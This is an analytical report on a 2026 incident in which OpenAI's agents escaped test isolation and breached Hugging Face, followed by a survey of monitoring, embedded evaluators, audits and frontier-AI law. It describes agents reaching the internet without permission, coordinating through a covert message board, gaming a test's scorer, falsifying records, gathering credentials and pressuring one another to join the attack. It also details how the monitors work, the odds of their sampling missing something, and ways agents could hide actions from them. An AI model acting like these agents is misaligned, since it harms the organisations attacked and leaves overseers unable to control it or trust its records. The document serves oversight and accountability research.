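OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the behaviour back to May. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but others found the note and added their own. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access at about that time.

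On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about one of the cybersecurity tests. Staff investigated and found that agents were using an internal software service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI replaced it and fixed the flaws it had found, which also erased the messages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of this response did not know about the message board, even though other staff had identified it eight days earlier. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

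The slow response may have made the later attack more likely. The model responsible for most of the attack was in training while agents could use the first message board. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had reinforced the probing.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the first public account of the message board was a conference talk on 5 August. The table compares OpenAI's delays in three cases.

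| What happened | Safeguard relied on | Who noticed, and when | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training exchanged messages from 12 May | Isolation of each agent | An OpenAI team, about two weeks later | 5 August, 12 weeks after the first message |
| Agents in a test reached the internet on 8 July and breached Hugging Face from 11 July | The same isolation, repaired | Hugging Face, which cut them off on 13 July; OpenAI on 19 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
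| A model in training reached the internet around 20 September | Stronger isolation, with monitoring | OpenAI's monitors, within 15 minutes | Within a week |

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI's later timeline shows that the alert came three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, and that it concerned OpenAI's own systems, which agents were by then also attacking.

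Anthropic took longer to disclose its own failures. On 30 July it announced that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of which took place in April, at least three months before the announcement.

### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI had stronger safeguards but did not use them in these tests. It was already monitoring the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. The company says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. After the incident, it also ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. With these in place, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

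OpenAI could truthfully have said in June that it monitored its models' reasoning, and an outsider could easily have been too reassured by that. A safety case should have listed every place where the monitors ran. A reviewer would then have seen that they were missing from the tests in which models practised cyberattacks with the fewest restrictions.

The isolation failed because agents combined several previously unknown flaws. It's hard to blame a company for not fixing an unknown flaw, but the sightings in May and the alert in June were known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The second failure seems worse, because better detection would not have corrected it.

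### What were the agents trying to do?

OpenAI's first explanation was that the models wanted secret information to help them cheat on the test. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what agents had written and done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) agrees that the agents were cheating, but concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

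Each task asked an agent to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, but nobody told the agents this. Within hours of setting up the new message board, agents had worked out how to produce the codes without doing the tasks. They had read a public description of the test and expected an automated scorer to check how they got each code and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how to fool the scorer. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting their codes.

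About 1,200 agents used the board and posted over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, then joined because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated another agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

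Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which adds to the doubts about having AI systems supervise one another. METR itself had to rely on AI supervision, delegating much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that Sol misled it.

The agents also falsified actions or results in about 7 percent of the records. METR found only small and obvious attempts at this, and whenever agents explained their reasons, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But after July, anyone reviewing a developer's claim that its models have never attempted subversion has good reason to ask how the developer knows its records are accurate.

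METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions and could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

### How close was this to a takeover?

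None of the known incidents was an attempt to seize power over a society. The agents in July were trying to get a passing score on a test, and people could still stop them. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Other agents later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the main model away once it understood what was happening.

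The July events are most informative about the last of the three things that a seizure of control needs, a failure to stop it. OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet for 11 days before the company noticed, and the first people to stop any of them worked for the victim. Estimates of how likely staff would be to stop a more capable system should account for this.

The events also give some support to the argument that systems with harmless goals may still seek resources and access. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that the group might use later. Researchers had mostly seen such behaviour in artificial experiments, but here it affected real companies. The conditions were unusual, however. The tests rewarded breaking into software, many of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once. Ninety-three percent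 of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents might never have attacked anyone if they had been given an acceptable way to give up.

The agents wrote down what they were doing, often with great excitement. The incident is therefore a poor test of whether developers would catch a system that hid its plans, which is the kind of scheming that worries people most.

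METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also points to reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, and to an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute about unsanctioned behaviour in its own cyber tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

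CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment failed as much as security did. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. It does seem to have been a major warning shot. Her suggestion that it might be the last is a forecast, and the September incident was at least a smaller warning of the same kind.

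### Promises to pause

Developers also give assurances about their own conduct. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it removed that pledge in February 2026, citing competition. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic made this change openly. But under the new condition, the promise no longer applies in a close race, which is when a company has the strongest reason to cut corners. Voluntary pledges also guarantee little, because the company that makes one can rewrite it, as Anthropic did.

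OpenAI did pause parts of its work in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that involved executing code. It then suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second reason, early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Sam Altman gave another reason, according to thezvi, who quotes him as telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

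On 26 August OpenAI wrote that it had built more controls to isolate risky work from the internet. Less than four weeks later, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

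These decisions were expensive, so they are better evidence of good intentions than a written commitment would be. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging, since OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had access to the model. But the two training pauses each followed an escape, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training.

Before OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, it moved the training into offline environments, which it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's conclusion that agents could not "trivially exploit" any of the ways out without the monitors noticing. This does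 not rule out a difficult route, which a more capable model might find.

### How good is the rebuilt monitoring?

OpenAI now relies much more on detecting escapes quickly. It described its new monitoring system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

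Monitoring everything closely would take too much computing power, so the system works in stages. Probes first scan the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. If they flag something, an AI reviewer reads the reasoning and actions behind it, and an investigating agent can then go through the whole history. For sensitive work, another automated check compares that history with network records before the system decides whether to alert a person.

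The probes may miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* explains that OpenAI therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the traffic that the probes do not flag. If the probes miss a new behaviour completely and each instance is sampled separately, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one of *k* instances is

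1 − 0.95^k.

The chance that the sample includes at least one instance of the behaviour is 5 percent if there is one instance, about 51 percent if there are 14 and about 95 percent if there are 59. The sample is therefore likely to pick up something that hundreds of agents are doing, but it would probably miss a single decisive act. The reviewer would also have to recognise the behaviour.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. These are the company's own figures, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. OpenAI had also already used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at catching exactly this behaviour, so they should do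 well on the replay even if they would do badly on something new.

A replay also cannot test how staff respond to an alert. In June, staff received an alert, found the message board and let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The September escape is better evidence because it was real and unrehearsed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, a great improvement on 11 days. But this is only one case, reported by the company itself, and the total number of escapes is unknown because some may have gone unnoticed.

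Agents can also avoid monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

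## Can outside evaluators verify what developers say?

OpenAI says it now monitors every internal deployment in which a frontier model uses tools. To confirm this, an outsider would need a list of those deployments from someone other than the monitoring team, such as records of which models ran on which computers. The outsider could then check that list for deployments missing from the monitor's logs.

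Verifying a developer's claims takes expertise, because a gap in the logs could come from a harmless test or from a system that nobody monitors. It also takes independence, because an evaluator who stands to lose by reporting a gap may decide it was harmless. The evaluator needs access to both sets of records and to people who can explain them. Unless the evaluator also has the right to publish, nobody outside the company will learn the findings.

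Developers have often given outside evaluators access without the full right to publish their findings. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. In a deeper review of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

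Evaluators can get better terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In it, METR states that, except where noted, none of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but they at least know what METR thinks of the redactions.

### What each degree of access can establish

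In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that, according to Fortune (2026), calls for independent safety audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe one system. The Decoder equates this level with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. An auditor could report that a model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but would have to take the company's word that its customers use the same model.

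Auditors at AAL-2 see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. They could test OpenAI's claim about monitoring by comparing records and questioning staff, though they would probably still have to assume that the records were genuine.

AAL-3 requires less trust in the company, and at AAL-4 auditors can rule out significant deception by it. To confirm the monitoring claim at AAL-4, auditors would have to establish that OpenAI had no undisclosed computers and had not edited its logs. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

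The case for examining the whole company is strong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests with safeguards turned off, so even a careful audit of the public version of ChatGPT would have missed them.

AI systems could also deceive an auditor without the company's knowledge, for example by altering the logs the company hands over. In October METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security.

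Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw the conclusion automatically when those conditions change.

### Two ways of letting evaluators in

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor working inside a developer with access to its internal systems. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The fear has some basis. The evaluator METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believes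 they saw nothing sensitive.

Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and in October it announced a scheme with three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Under these terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Those in the top tier, so far only METR, have similar publication rights and work almost as employees do.

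The four assessors that OpenAI signed in November each have a separate task. Apollo will test OpenAI's four claims about subversion. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI also intends to have METR assess the monitors. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internal activity during training.

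The table compares the main terms. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo's announcement as Mowshowitz quotes it, and press reports.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six people from METR | Six people from Apollo for four months; Transluce for six weeks; METR and Goodfire |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, records and tools, depending on each assessor's task |
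| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publishing what staff say | METR publishes its own findings, subject to the redactions below | Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI, or must establish the fact independently |
| Veto over findings | None | Apollo and Transluce reach their own conclusions, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
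| Redactions | Only in narrowly defined categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential or non-public information; Apollo and Transluce can say how redactions affected their conclusions |

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if the logs confirm it or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers could learn something from a long list of refusals. But logs rarely record a manager discouraging people from raising an alarm, so such facts could easily stay unpublished.

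The rule about internal-only models may matter more. Transluce will have access to at least one, but it will publish only about released models. The model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack was still in training, and a developer's most capable systems will often be unreleased. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, so somebody besides the company's managers will at least see them.

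Under Anthropic's terms, METR cannot see model architecture, so if a new design made a model's chain of thought less informative, METR might notice the effect but be unable to find the cause.

### Was Altman's promise kept?

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", which Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher, called "an awkward overpromise". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. This account comes from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

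Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the scheme does not meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI's announcement linked the scheme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for testing key safety claims. Transluce expects broader access for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

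Judging by the published terms, the critics seem right about the promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Whether the narrower scheme is good enough depends on its purpose. Apollo can test four written claims without reading everyone's messages, but access limited in advance is a poor way to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. An evaluator who could read staff messages in early July might have noticed that the team repairing an overloaded service did not know about the agents' message board, while one limited to a list of approved contacts probably would have missed this.

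### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring the chain of thought. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

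Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given that access for her work and could not get it removed afterwards.

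OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and committed a breach of trust beyond what they had described. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the three what the further breach was. METR declined to comment.

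Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. The three dismissed employees feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, which is some evidence that it did not. The effect on the remaining staff could last longer, because employees who don't know which conversation broke the rules have a reason to say less to the next evaluator, even if OpenAI was right about all three. Written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would protect honest employees as well as the company's secrets.

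### Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting, so a harsh audit could have cost Andersen much more than the audit fee. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm collapsed in 2002. Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required independent directors on each company's board to choose the auditor. It also set up a public body to inspect audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

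AI evaluators have tried to avoid Andersen's most obvious conflict of interest. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce also accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it.

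Goodfire is harder to classify. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that helps improve a model is badly placed to judge it afterwards.

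Developers still control access when evaluators refuse payment. METR evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement because anyone can download them. It could not study OpenAI's unreleased models that way, so an evaluator that offends a developer may lose the chance to do its most important work. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who will work there.

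The power to choose matters most when a developer can also keep reports private. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and that any evaluator would miss the problem 20 percent of the time but never raise a false alarm. If the developer hires one evaluator and has to publish the result, a clean report should lower the suspicion to about 2 percent. Now suppose it privately hires five evaluators, whose errors are independent, and publishes one favourable report. If the problem exists, the chance that at least one of the five misses it is

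1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

A reader who knew about this selection should lower the suspicion only to about 7 percent, but one who didn't would be misled. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also propose public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

Under a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would assign the auditors. There is good evidence for this from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar system in a study published in 2013. Some factories hired and paid their own auditors as usual. Others were randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely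 to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. Part of the improvement probably came from the repeat measurements. Such checks would be much harder to do for an AI model's aims than for smoke.

Governments could also pay for evaluators directly, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute. Evaluators would then not depend on developers' money, but a government eager to have the most powerful AI may not want to hear bad news about it. Evaluators have interests too. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all three groups would probably get more work if audits became normal. The Decoder reports that AVERI's donors include an AI insurance business and employees of leading AI companies.

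### When an evaluator finds a problem

Anthropic compares its scheme to the way regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to stop what it is doing, whereas METR can only report its findings to Anthropic and then the public. Banks also get larger teams of examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

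Evaluators can sometimes persuade developers to act. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. METR's review of a report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 shows both this influence and its limits. METR (2026) reviewed a version from February and another that it received in March, and said it expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the later one. METR promised an updated review if any changes affected its opinions, but it could not make Anthropic publish anything.

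The embedded teams have produced little so far. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, after its six staff had gained access, but it does not attribute either review to the embedded team in its list of publications. Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* is that METR questioned a risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports since 2025, so these reviews are weak evidence of what embedding adds. At OpenAI, Transluce's six weeks begin in early December. Apollo plans two reports, one on what training rewarded and another on tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion.

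Even a good review leaves outsiders relying on the reviewer. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it noted that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey and internal monitoring. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers who accept the result are trusting METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR does not profit from Anthropic's models.

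A report may also come too late. Suppose Apollo found signs in the middle of a training run that a model was hiding its plans. Writing the report and agreeing on redactions could take weeks, and the run might finish first. Transluce can take disputes about access and redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the board committee that will receive its full findings. That could work faster than publication if the committee is willing to overrule the company's managers.

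Developers could also agree in advance to pause when an embedded evaluator reports a serious problem, and to resume only once the evaluator has checked the fix. OpenAI has proposed an automatic pause when safety alerts go unanswered. Extending it to evaluators' warnings would give evaluators real power over a run, but a company could withdraw such a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

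## What do laws and government agreements require?

The European Union and several American states now have laws on frontier AI. Developers cannot withdraw from these laws as they can from a promise to their evaluators. The laws mostly require developers to describe their safety work and report accidents, which is much less than the proof of safety that Russell asks for.

In the table, SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 are California laws, and the RAISE Act is a New York law. Illinois has SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related laws on frontier safety.

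| Instrument | What it requires on loss of control | Who checks | Penalty | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories assess loss of control under a written safety framework | The AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | None of its own | Published July 2025 |
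| SB 53 | A published plan for catastrophic risks, including a model evading control; reports of some incidents | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 813 | Nothing directly; the state will approve verifiers that developers may hire | The Government Operations Agency | None for developers | 1 January 2027, with criteria due a year later |
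| AB 1405 | Nothing directly; AI auditors must join a state register | The same agency | None for developers | Signed September 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Published safety protocols; incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company's auditor | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

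The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI (2026) has written a single governance framework for the code and SB 53 that covers loss of control, among other risks. The Accord has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

### Publishing a plan

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Each company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. If it makes a material change to the plan, it must publish its reasons within 30 days.

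Outsiders can compare the company's conduct with its plan. The law now also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But the company writes its own plan, and the law sets no limit on risk. A company whose plan tolerated a 5 percent chance of AI takeover could comply by following it. It could also drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, by publishing a justification.

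California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). The case for the milder law, according to Brookings, is that structured transparency builds the evidence for later regulation without halting progress on a valuable technology. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough for catastrophic risks. It isn't enough for the risk of takeover, since a company can accurately describe a dangerous practice and continue with it.

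### Reporting incidents

Incident reports show how often safeguards fail in practice, but they cover only failures that the law counts as incidents. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

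OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face under these definitions. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and OpenAI could have argued that the agents were trying to fool a test's scorer rather than the company's monitors. The most useful warnings about takeover will probably be failures that hurt nobody, and SB 53 leaves out most of them.

Deadlines for reporting an incident begin only when the developer knows about it, so a short deadline does not guarantee an early report. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU code allows five days for a serious security breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. OpenAI's agents were on the internet for 11 days before the company noticed, so even a 72-hour rule would have allowed 14 days between the escape and the report.

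Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Both these summaries and the incident reports are confidential, though from 2027 the public will get an anonymized annual account of incidents. Officials may become better informed, but the public will still have to trust those officials.

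California's $1 million fine is small for a large company. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in that much in about 13 minutes, and the EU could fine it up to $1.2 billion.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, but the list does not include outside evaluators. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, an outside evaluator, would probably get little help from these provisions for that communication, though California's general whistleblower law might still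 apply.

### Submitting to audit

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but has not required developers to use them. GovBuddy's text of *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to build or run an AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers have some reason to take part, because a court may consider an audit as evidence if somebody later sues over harm.

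The companion law, AB 1405, sets standards of independence and integrity for registered auditors, according to CIO Dive. A version from before the law passed, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405*, banned conflicts of interest and let people report auditors' misconduct to the state. These rules only partly address the problem that ruined Arthur Andersen, because SB 813 lets the audited company pay its verifier market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

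An audit also gives less assurance when the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own plan. The auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a plan that leaves out the most dangerous part of the company's work.

### Can anyone stop a training run?

SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a model's training, release or internal use. New York's RAISE Act likewise relies on disclosure and fines. The Accord leaves every decision with the companies that signed it. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would struggle to use that power against a training run or a model that never leaves the company.

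The clearest proposal for a government power to suspend AI models is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, helped write. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary renews it on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

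This would be a real power to stop training, but the burden of proof would be on the government. Officials would also depend on someone telling them about the danger. In July, Hugging Face locked out the agents six days before OpenAI discovered the breach, so an order could not have prevented the attack, though it could have stopped OpenAI from continuing to train the model responsible.

The bill's other requirements are stricter than California's. Developers would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not anybody was hurt. The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier, which would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. A developer could therefore no longer withhold an unfavourable report from the government, though it would still choose the verifier.

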